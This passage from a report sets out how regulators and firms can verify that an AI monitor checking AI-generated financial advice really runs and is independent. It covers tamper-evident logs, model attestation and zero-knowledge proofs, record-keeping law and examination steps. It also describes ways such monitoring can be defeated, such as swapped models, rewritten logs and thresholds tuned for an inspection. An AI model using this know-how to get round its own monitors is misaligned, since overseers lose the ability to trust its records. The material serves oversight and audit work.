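If the two match, the entry is in the log. Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold, so a proof needs only 20 hashes for a log of 2²⁰, or about a million, entries. The firm in the running example, with three records for each suggestion, would take nearly three years to write that many. The proof would be 640 bytes, and the auditor would see no other client's data.

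The tree can also show that a log has only grown. An auditor who kept the top hash from last month can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that this month's log begins with exactly the same entries. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Signatures show who wrote an entry. The monitor signs each verdict with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine. The log can sign too, as in Laurie and colleagues' system, where it returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. Anyone who holds the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply that proof is evidence that the log has misbehaved.

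The log's owner could still rebuild the whole tree and issue a new top hash. The firm can guard against this by depositing each top hash with someone outside the firm, such as its auditor. With one deposit a day, somebody could rewrite the entries for that day's roughly 330 suggestions before sending the hash. An hourly deposit takes little more work and leaves much less time for this. The firm could also show one version of the log to the auditor and another to the regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not prevent this, so the outsiders have to compare the hashes they receive.

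| Method | Detects | Does not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each entry | A changed entry, if an outsider has the original hash | A deleted entry |
| Chain of hashes | A change, deletion or insertion before the last hash an outsider holds | A complete rewrite if no outsider holds a hash |
| Merkle tree | The same, with much shorter proofs | The same, or different versions for different readers |
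| Signature | An entry from someone without the key | A false entry from someone with the key |
| Deposit of the top hash | A rewrite of anything logged before the deposit | A rewrite before the deposit |

All five methods protect an entry only once it is in the log. Suppose a programming error makes the monitor record "compliant" whenever it times out. The month would have 10,000 verdicts for 10,000 deliveries, every hash would be correct and the auditor's copy would match, even though 50 of the verdicts were false.

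The firm might still find those 50 from other evidence. If a normal check takes about seven seconds and these all ended exactly at the time limit, someone should investigate. The system that holds client records can also keep its own log of requests. If that log has no request from the monitor for a signed questionnaire, a verdict that supposedly relied on one is suspect.

Missing entries are easier to prevent than false ones. The delivery service can reject any suggestion that arrives without a signed receipt showing that the log has accepted the verdict on it. Laurie and colleagues hope that browsers will eventually treat website certificates the same way and reject any that are not in a log.

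### Proving which model produced a verdict

A firm may in good faith log the wrong version of its monitor. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a supplier could run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises, and customers would see only the results. The firm might then record the name of the model it tested beside verdicts from a cheaper one.

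Hardware attestation is one safeguard. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. If the software also hashes the model and signs each verdict together with its inputs, an auditor can confirm that the verdicts came from the model the firm tested. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast, but it requires trust in the manufacturer and in the design of the protected area.

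A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The supplier publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes all the model's billions of numbers without revealing them. With each verdict, the supplier provides a proof that the committed model produces this output from this input. The auditor does not need to see the model, and the proof can keep the client's data hidden too. The design in *NanoZK* (2026) includes a step that compares the commitment with the model the supplier announced.

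Such proofs take far longer to produce than the verdicts themselves. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a method called zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A language model needs a new pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove.

Proving a monitor's verdict should take much less computation than proving a generator's answer, because the verdict can be a single word. According to Xia and colleagues, the 803 seconds covers a pass over 2,048 tokens of input, enough for a short file and a draft. At that rate, proving all 10,000 verdicts in the running example would take about 93 days of processor time, so finishing within a month would require four processors. Proving a random 1% would take about 22 hours on one processor. The auditor would have to choose that sample after the supplier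 issued the verdicts, since the supplier could otherwise use the advertised model only for those cases.

The time needed to produce a proof varies widely with the method and the size of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, where a proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it checks only one path through the model's calculations. Its proofs are about 3.4 MB each and include some of the model's numbers, which a supplier may not want to reveal. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves up to 174 tokens a minute, though only for models with at most 270 million parameters. They also cite a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion. If that is right, a firm could prove every verdict, but the figure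 comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both show that a particular program ran on particular inputs, but not that its verdict was right. If the monitor receives a summary that wrongly describes a cautious client as adventurous, the proof will show that the correct model ran on the wrong summary. If the firm in the running example had proved every verdict, all 37 misses would have come with valid proofs.

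*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to measuring quality. According to Xia and colleagues, it can prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. For a 512-token input, the proofs took 16 seconds for the smallest model and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters. An auditor might adapt this to seeded cases to test a supplier's claims about its monitor, but the result would still depend on how the auditor labelled the cases. For most advice firms, running seeded cases every night is a simpler way to notice that a supplier has changed its model.

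### What the law requires firms to keep

The main record-keeping rules cover parts of the log but do not mention a software monitor's verdict. In the US, broker-dealers must follow Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4, published in the online federal code (eCFR) as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. As of July 2026, the rule requires firms to keep copies of communications sent, "and any approvals thereof", for at least three years. A suggestion that reaches a client is clearly a communication, and a verdict that releases it is arguably an approval. A draft that the gate blocked is less clearly covered, although the firm needs it to calculate the miss rate. Firms must also keep each compliance manual until three years after they stop using it, which may well extend to the monitor's written rules.

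The SEC amended the rule's requirements for electronic storage in a release published on 3 November 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). Firms can now choose between storage that nobody can overwrite and a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion that lets them re-create the original record. The SEC added the second option so that firms could use their ordinary business systems. A hash chain alone satisfies neither option, because it reveals that someone changed an entry but cannot restore the old text.

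Article 72 of the European Commission's 2016 regulation requires investment firms to store records so that a regulator can "reconstitute each key stage" of every transaction. Corrections and the earlier contents must be easy to find, and the records must be impossible to alter in any other way. Article 76 requires firms to keep recordings of conversations and messages about orders available to the client for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

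The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1254* (2021) contains the current minimum list of records that firms must keep. For advice to retail clients, the list covers the date and time, the product recommended and the suitability report. It also includes compliance reports to the management body, but no verdict on individual pieces of advice. A firm could keep everything on the list and still be unable to show that its monitor had checked a particular client's advice. National regulators may demand additional records.

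The EU's AI Act deals with logs directly only for high-risk systems. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists specific fields for only one category of biometric system, so AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to the Act, advises firms to decide what to log based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

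Article 19 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. A bank that builds and uses its own system will generally have both sets of duties, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*.

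These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal protection (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the logging duties for a system that advises patients could still change. Investment advice is not on the high-risk list, so most financial advice systems fall outside all three articles.

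More specific guidance may come from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. It published a toolkit for supervising AI in May 2026 and is now reviewing how firms keep records of their AI systems, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

### Keeping records without keeping too much

A complete log contains a lot of personal information, such as debts, retirement plans and sometimes illnesses. The amended AI Act confirms that data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, and Article 26 allows that law to override the six-month minimum. The GDPR does not let firms keep identifiable data longer than they need it. But unsuitable advice can take many years to cause a visible loss. A client who receives poor pension advice at 40 may not discover it until she retires,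 long after a three-year retention period ends.

The firm can delete old client data without breaking the hash chain or the tree if it keeps the data in a separate store and puts only its hash in the log. When the retention period ends, it deletes the data and leaves the hash, so auditors can still check the rest of the log. A plain hash is not safe for short answers, because anyone could hash the numbers 1 to 5 and see which one matches a client's risk score. The software should add a long random number to each answer before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

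Once the data are gone, nobody can reconstruct the check. The firm can still keep totals of verdicts, overrides and confirmed breaches for each version of the monitor. These totals contain no personal data if the groups are large enough. The firm can't use them to resolve an individual complaint, but they may show that one version missed many breaches of the same kind.

### Verdicts that nobody can reproduce

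An auditor who wants to repeat a check from last year may find that the supplier has withdrawn the AI model. Rule 17a-4 deals with a similar problem in reports on unusual activity in customer accounts, which firms must keep or be able to reproduce for 18 months. If a firm's computer system has changed and can no longer produce a report in its original format, the firm may run the old data through the new system, with a record explaining each relevant change. If the firm cannot reproduce the report at all, it must supply the settings it used. The provision does not cover advice monitors, but it would be sensible to apply the same approach to them.

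Running an old case through a new monitor shows only what the new monitor would decide. The firm can make the comparison more useful by running both versions on the same seeded cases before switching and logging the results. For example, the log might show that the old version missed 12 of 160 unsuitable suggestions and the new one missed 4. If the new monitor then flags advice from last year, an auditor will know that the old one may have missed it.

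A firm that runs an openly available model can keep a copy. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 64 GB, which fits on an inexpensive drive. The firm should also archive the software that ran the model. Coded rules are even easier to preserve, and they give the same result every time. With a closed model, the firm depends on its contract, which could require the supplier to keep each version available for a set period after replacing it.

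Even the same version can give different verdicts on the same draft, because model output is often partly random and small differences in hardware can change the calculations. One failed attempt to reproduce a verdict therefore does not prove the log is false. The firm can measure the normal variation by rerunning 200 logged checks each month while the version is still available. If 196 usually match and one month only 160 do, the supplier may have changed the model without notice, or the log may not describe the checks that took place.

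## How a regulator can examine a claim of independence

A firm with a good log can show which monitor gave which verdict. A regulator still has to decide whether that monitor was independent, and the firm's word is a poor basis for the decision. An examination can move in seven steps from the firm's statement to tests that the firm did not design. The early steps take little effort and help the examiners choose what to test later.

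### The firm's exact claim

Suppose the firm in the running example advertises that "every recommendation is independently checked". This could refer to separate staff, protected settings or separate errors, so almost any evidence would fit it. The examiners should ask for statements that evidence could contradict, such as these:

- In September 2026, the monitor checked every retail investment suggestion before release.
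- Nobody who reported to the head of advice could change the monitor, its threshold or the gate.
- The monitor missed no more than 5% of the generator's own breaches.

This step requires only a letter from the regulator, and a director of the firm should sign the reply. The reply settles what to test and makes it harder for the firm to change its story, though it proves nothing about the monitor. It is a bad sign if the answers from the marketing department, the board papers and the engineers all differ. A firm may also admit that it has never measured the third figure, which is honest, but it should then stop advertising as if it had.

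### A map of shared dependencies

The examiners next list what the generator and the monitor each rely on, including base models, suppliers, training examples, client data and rule texts. For this they need the firm's contracts and settings, and the suppliers' technical documents. The firm's own diagram is a useful start, but invoices and network records are better evidence of which outside services each component uses. If the diagram names two suppliers but both components send their requests to one company's servers, the firm needs to explain the discrepancy.

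A list like this can show that the components share something, but not that the sharing causes misses or that the examiners have found every dependency.

Examiners can go further by running a small experiment in a test copy of the system. They take a draft that the monitor flagged as a breach because the client is cautious, change "cautious" to "adventurous" in the generator's summary, leave the signed questionnaire alone and resubmit the same draft. A monitor that reads the questionnaire should still flag it. If the monitor now passes the draft, it relies on the summary, even if the diagram shows otherwise.

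### Access rights and change history

To find out who could interfere with the monitor, examiners need records taken directly from the systems that control logins, code and settings, along with payroll records and reporting lines. Screenshots prepared by the firm are not enough. The firm may have cleaned up its permissions as recently as the week before the visit, so examiners should also choose several past dates and ask for the list of permissions as it stood on each.

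The history of changes may reveal more than the permissions. A threshold that rose just before each product launch, at the request of the head of advice, would be strong evidence against functional independence. A shared administrator password is also a bad sign, because nobody can tell who made a change. The examiners can also ask an advice engineer to try loosening the threshold in the test copy with an ordinary login. A successful attempt would show that engineers can loosen it regardless of the firm's access policy.

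These records are the best available evidence of organisational and functional independence, but they leave out informal pressure. The examiners should therefore interview the monitor's staff without their managers in the room.

### Tracing suggestions through the log

The examiners then follow a sample of suggestions from the client's question to delivery. They need to read each component's own entries and the client records. They also need to get the log's hashes from whoever holds them outside the firm, to detect later tampering.

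A sample drawn from the monitor's entries can't include a suggestion that the monitor never received. The examiners should therefore draw some cases from what clients received, including emails and telephone recordings, and trace each one back to a verdict. They should draw others from the monitor's flags and trace them forward to see whether the gate held those drafts.

Hand tracing is a slow way to find rare gaps. In the month when 50 of the firm's 10,000 suggestions went out unchecked, a random sample of 60 would have had a 26% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance would have required a sample of about 600. Software can match all 10,000 case numbers in minutes, so the examiners can spend their time on entries that need judgement, such as a reviewer's reason for overriding a flag.

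Bad results include a delivery without a verdict, a verdict dated after the delivery, and a verdict on a different text. A clean trace shows that the monitor ran, but not that its verdicts were correct.

### Switching the monitor off

In the test copy, the examiners disable the monitor and submit drafts. The gate should hold every one. They then test four other faults, in which the monitor responds too slowly or returns an error message, an unreadable verdict, or an approval for another draft. If suggestions can reach clients by app, email and telephone, the examiners have 15 combinations of fault and channel to try.

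Some of the tests should run at the volume of the firm's busiest hour, because a gate that holds one draft while the monitor is down may release hundreds when its queue fills. When the monitor is running again, the held drafts should go through it rather than straight to clients.

A single unchecked draft released during the test disproves the claim that nothing goes out unchecked. If the gate holds every draft, that is good evidence only about the test copy, so the examiners also have to confirm that its code and settings match those of the live system. A request for a copy should not surprise firms, because IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, recommended in 2021 that they test AI in an environment separate from the live one.

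Supervisors often ask whether a firm can shut its AI down. Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, says in IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), a podcast for UK investment managers, that a firm should be able to show that it can do this if necessary. In an advice system, that usually means stopping the generator. A firm could do so within seconds and still send out unchecked advice whenever the monitor fails, so examiners should test both the shutdown and whether advice stops when the monitor fails.

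### The regulator's own seeded cases

After checking whether the monitor runs and who controls it, the examiners test whether it recognises a breach. They write their own seeded cases and put them through the monitor as if the generator had produced them. Because the monitor looks up each client's records, the examiners also need permission to add fictitious clients to the test copy. The firm should not see any of the cases beforehand.

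Suppose the examiners submit 300 breaches and the monitor catches them all. If its true miss rate on such cases were *m*, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰.

At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of finding no misses in 300 cases is 4.9%. If the examiners find none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate on such cases is below about 1%. A single miss would raise this limit to about 1.6%. They would need about 3,000 cases without a miss to lower it to 0.1%.

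The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are separate tests. If they are variations on 20 templates, and the monitor treats every version of a template alike, the limit is about 14%.

Even 300 entirely different cases do not show whether the monitor catches breaches peculiar to the generator. Suppose another firm's generator and monitor share a base model that learned an old pension allowance. The old figure causes 30 of the generator's 200 breaches each month. The monitor passes those 30 and catches the other 170. Examiners who write cases from experience will probably include excessive fees, missing warnings and unsuitable funds, but may not think of advice based on an allowance that changed two years ago. The monitor would then score 300 out of 300 while missing 15% of the generator's breaches.

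The map of dependencies can reduce this risk. If it shows that both models finished training before the allowance changed, the examiners can write cases that depend on the new figure. They can do this only for the dependencies they have found.

The examiners should also submit 300 compliant suggestions. The monitor in the running example wrongly flags 3% of compliant suggestions in live use, so it should flag about nine of these. If it flags 60, the firm may have made the monitor stricter for the visit, and the examiners should compare its current threshold with the one in the log.

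### Having outsiders relabel real suggestions

In the last step, specialists from outside the firm read a sample of the suggestions that the monitor passed, because only the generator's real output contains breaches that nobody thought to write as test cases. They read each suggestion alongside the client's original records and the regulator's text of the rules. Two specialists should label each suggestion separately, without seeing the monitor's verdict. The sample should include a few suggestions that the monitor flagged, so that the specialists can't assume that every one passed.

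In the running example, the firm estimates that about 9 breaches got through that month. The outsiders read 300 of the roughly 900 hard drafts that the monitor passed, and they should find about 12 breaches. If they do, the firm's estimate can't be right, because the sample alone contains more missed breaches than the firm estimated for the whole month.

The firm will dispute some of the labels. If it wins four disputes, the count falls to eight, which no longer contradicts the estimate outright. But eight breaches in a third of those drafts suggest about 24 in all of them, so the estimate would still look much too low.

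This step provides the most direct evidence of failure independence, or the lack of it. Together with the number of breaches the monitor caught, it gives the miss rate on the generator's own breaches, which examiners need for the coincident-failure ratio. If the monitor missed none of the seeded cases, examiners can divide by the 1% limit instead of zero. For the firm with the old pension allowance, the ratio is at least about 15 (15% divided by 1%).

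Labelling the drafts is also the slowest and most intrusive step. At ten minutes per draft, the two labellers need 100 hours in total, and they read financial details that people never agreed to share with a stranger. The firm can remove names and addresses, but it must leave in the debts, ages and plans because the labellers need them to judge whether the advice was suitable.

### Which evidence to trust most

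The table ranks the evidence by how hard it is for the firm to shape, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | Who decides what it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's statement | The firm | The wording is too vague to be false |
| Policies, contracts and organisation charts | The firm | Staff do not follow them |
| The firm's own test results | The firm | The cases were easy, or the monitor's developers had seen them |
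| Access records and change history | The examiners, if they choose the dates | Shared passwords and informal pressure leave no trace |
| Log entries matched across components | The examiners | The records are perfect and the verdicts are wrong |
| Switch-off tests and the regulator's seeded cases | The examiners | The test copy differs from the live system, or the cases from real breaches |
| Outsiders' labels on real suggestions | The examiners | The labels are mistaken, or the sample is too small |

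Examiners still need the weaker kinds of evidence, because the strongest cannot answer every question. A payroll record can show in an afternoon who sets the bonuses of the monitor's engineers, which relabelling cannot reveal. The ranking is most useful when two pieces of evidence on the same question conflict. If a firm reports that its monitor missed 1% of its own test cases, and outsiders find 12 missed breaches in 300 drafts, the examiners should believe the outsiders. They can give the firm's results more weight by rerunning its test themselves.

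### What securities regulators can use now

IOSCO published its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) on 25 May 2026, giving regulators a common starting point. The toolkit is not binding, and IOSCO intends supervisors to use it on inspections. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), it covers governance and risk management, suppliers, disclosure, and record-keeping and reporting, with sample questions for examinations. Nathanail adds that it suggests sources supervisors can use to check a firm's answers.

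These areas correspond fairly closely to the first four steps: disclosure to the firm's claim, suppliers to the map of dependencies, governance to access and changes, and records to the log. Nathanail says a firm should be able to show how it selected its supplier, that it understood what it was buying, and how it monitors the model. She also expects it to document the decisions of its board and senior managers. A firm could do all of this well and still have a monitor with the same blind spots as its generator, so supervisors would need to add tests like those in the last three steps.

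The toolkit may also help supervisors examine claims about human review. The software supplier ipushpull reports, in *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms* (2026), that the toolkit describes four levels of oversight, from a person who decides everything to AI that acts without real-time review. Supervisors should work out for themselves which level a firm is at, and the log can help. A reviewer who cleared all 457 of the month's flagged drafts in two hours spent about 16 seconds on each, which hardly counts as a person approving every case.

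The FCA can watch some systems more closely through AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI in a controlled live market with real customers (Retail Banker International, 2026). The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first group's projects included financial advice, and the second's include targeted support for investments, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*, firms get guidance from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, and the programme covers how to evaluate, govern and monitor live systems.

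This is a promising place to test whether monitors and generators fail together, because the FCA could see drafts before and after the monitor acts. It is not an examination, though, because its purpose is to help firms use AI safely rather than to verify their claims. Firms also apply to take part, so a firm with a weak monitor can stay away.

It is unclear whether any authority has published a test of a monitor's independence. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of the programme in the first quarter of 2027 and could include such a test.

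### Suppliers that refuse access

A supplier may refuse to reveal its training data or even the base model it used to build the monitor. The consultancy iason lists limited access to suppliers' models among the difficulties financial supervisors face.

Nathanail says the firm remains responsible. She thinks a firm negotiating with a supplier should concentrate on asking the right questions rather than shifting the blame, because the firm still decides what data the model can use and what happens to its output. Article 31 of the European Commission's 2016 regulation, which covers outsourcing of important functions, also requires the firm to ensure that regulators have effective access to the relevant data and, where necessary, to the supplier's premises. It is doubtful whether this extends to a model's training data, because the firm has outsourced checking advice, not building the model.

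Examiners can do much of their work without the supplier's help. To switch the monitor off, submit seeded cases and relabel suggestions, they need only be able to send drafts and read verdicts. The map of dependencies will be the least complete part of the examination, and it is fair to treat an undisclosed base model as one that the monitor and the generator may share. The firm could still say that its monitor caught 300 breaches out of 300, but not that the two components have different origins. A supplier that won't tell its customer which base model it uses may be willing to tell a regulator in confidence.

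### Models that change after the visit

An examination covers only the versions the firm was running at the time. If the supplier updates the monitor every month and the examiners return after two years, they will have tested about one version in 24.

The regulator should therefore attach its findings to named versions and require the firm to report any change to either component. It can also hold back 100 seeded cases and submit them on a day the firm does not know in advance. Five or more misses would justify a new visit, because that many would occur by chance in fewer than one such test in 200 if the miss rate were still 1% or less. This test is much cheaper than a second examination, but it does not measure the generator's own errors, so somebody has to read the generator's drafts after any major change to it.

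### Regulators with the same base model

Reading drafts is expensive, so a regulator may want a language model to do some of it. But IOSCO reports that most of the members that answered its survey did not use AI to support their own monitoring, and the few that did mainly looked for anomalies in routine data and public filings. Disruption Banking's *IOSCO publishes Report on Supervisory Technology (SupTech)* (2026) says that a separate survey of 49 jurisdictions found strong ambitions for machine learning but not enough money. XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI's appetite for good data* (2026) adds that authorities worried about opaque models and unrepresentative data.

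Regulators should also worry about using the same models as the firms they supervise. Suppose a regulator's tool screens the 900 hard drafts that the monitor in the running example passed, which contain 35 missed breaches. The tool caught 80% of breaches in the regulator's own trials, but it shares a base model with the firm's monitor, so it catches only 7 of these 35, or 20%. The regulator assumes the 80% rate still applies and estimates that 7 / 0.8, or about 9, breaches got through. This matches the firm's own estimate, and the regulator would probably take the agreement as confirmation.

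A regulator can check its own tool by having people read a random sample of the drafts the tool passed, and by testing it on breaches that people found after a firm's monitor missed them. A-Team Insight reports that the FSB advises authorities to watch for reliance on common pre-trained models across the market. A regulator that follows this advice should include its own tools when it looks for that reliance.

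### Auditors paid by the firm

A regulator with too few specialists may rely on an outside auditor whom the firm has hired. The auditor may be better at testing AI than the regulator's staff, but has a reason not to upset the firm, which can choose another auditor next year.

A California law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

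An audit of an advice monitor could well fall within the definition. A monitor is an internal control, so whether its audit is covered depends on which law the firm needs the monitor for. If an adviser uses one to comply with California's own rules on investment advice, an outside audit of it seems to be covered, but an audit of a monitor that enforces only federal or FINRA rules is not. The same test would apply to a monitor that checks medical advice against state law.

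Auditors may accept reasonable pay from the firm, but may not have other interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not audit a system or control that they materially designed, developed or operated, so a consultant who wrote the monitor's rules could not later certify it. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, as an employee of the firm, had a material role in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's existing standards.

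The most useful provision for an examiner is probably the requirement that the audit report describe any important evidence or access the auditor lacked. If the auditor never saw the generator's drafts before the gate acted on them, the audit can't have measured the monitor's miss rate on those drafts.

The law has two serious limits for this purpose: it doesn't require any firm to have an audit, and the auditor delivers the report to the firm but has no duty to send a regulator a copy. It also leaves the choice of tests to industry standards, where suitable ones exist. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, warning that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered auditors to financial auditors. Both remarks come from Citizen Portal's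 summary of a legislative hearing.

The Chamber's objection has some force when applied to independence. One auditor might inspect the organisation chart, another might run 300 seeded cases, and both could certify the monitor as independent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, welcomed the law as a first step but told CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined set of expectations. A regulator could set such expectations by requiring every audit to report the monitor's miss rates on both seeded cases and the generator's own breaches.

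The regulator can address the problem of pay fairly directly by choosing the auditor and having the firm pay. The UK's FCA can already do this for "skilled person" reviews under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. If a firm has chosen its own auditor, the regulator can have someone else relabel 30 of the 300 drafts, so that an auditor who expects this check has less to gain from leniency.

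### How much to ask of a small firm

A full examination is expensive. Even at ten minutes each, writing 600 test suggestions takes 100 hours, and relabelling takes another 100. A firm of five people would also spend days on interviews and record requests. If the firm has to pay for the examination, it may go without a monitor, or buy both components from a large supplier that has already been examined. Many small firms could then have the same blind spots because they use the same supplier.

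The argument for examining small firms too is that losing her savings harms a client just as much when her adviser is small. Small firms also tend to have the weakest separation between generator and monitor, since one person may write the generator's prompt, set the monitor's threshold and pay everyone's wages. If regulators examined only large firms, the riskiest advice might move to small ones.

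Nathanail describes a "risk matrix" that combines the nature and complexity of the system, the level of human oversight and the possible effect on the client and the firm. This seems a better guide to how much attention a system deserves than the number of employees. An app that lets users transfer pensions without speaking to anyone deserves close attention even if three people run it, while a tool that explains fees to human advisers does not.

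For a very small firm, some steps would not work whatever its budget, because it has too few breaches to estimate the monitor's miss rate precisely. Suppose it makes 200 suggestions a month with the running example's error rates. Two outsiders who each read a whole year's output would spend 800 hours in total and find about 48 breaches, 9 of which the monitor had missed. The miss rate could then be anywhere from about 10% to 32%.

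Regulators can avoid most of this work where many firms use the same pair of components. Fifty firms of that size together produce 10,000 suggestions a month, so one examination of the supplier's system could measure the miss rate for all of them. The result would apply only to firms with the same versions, rules and thresholds and a similar mix of clients. Each firm would still need its own access rights check and switch-off test, which take a day or two. The regulator could also reuse its seeded cases, which would take about 5 hours per firm if 20 firms shared 600 cases, but it would have to replace them often because firms talk to one another.

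A firm with a narrow range of products can be even easier to examine. If its gate releases only funds from an approved list of ten, and the firm has 12 types of client, there are 120 combinations of fund and client type, and a specialist can check them all in about 20 hours. The examiners would then not need to estimate a miss rate for that part of the advice, but they would still have to confirm that the firm assigns each client to the right type.
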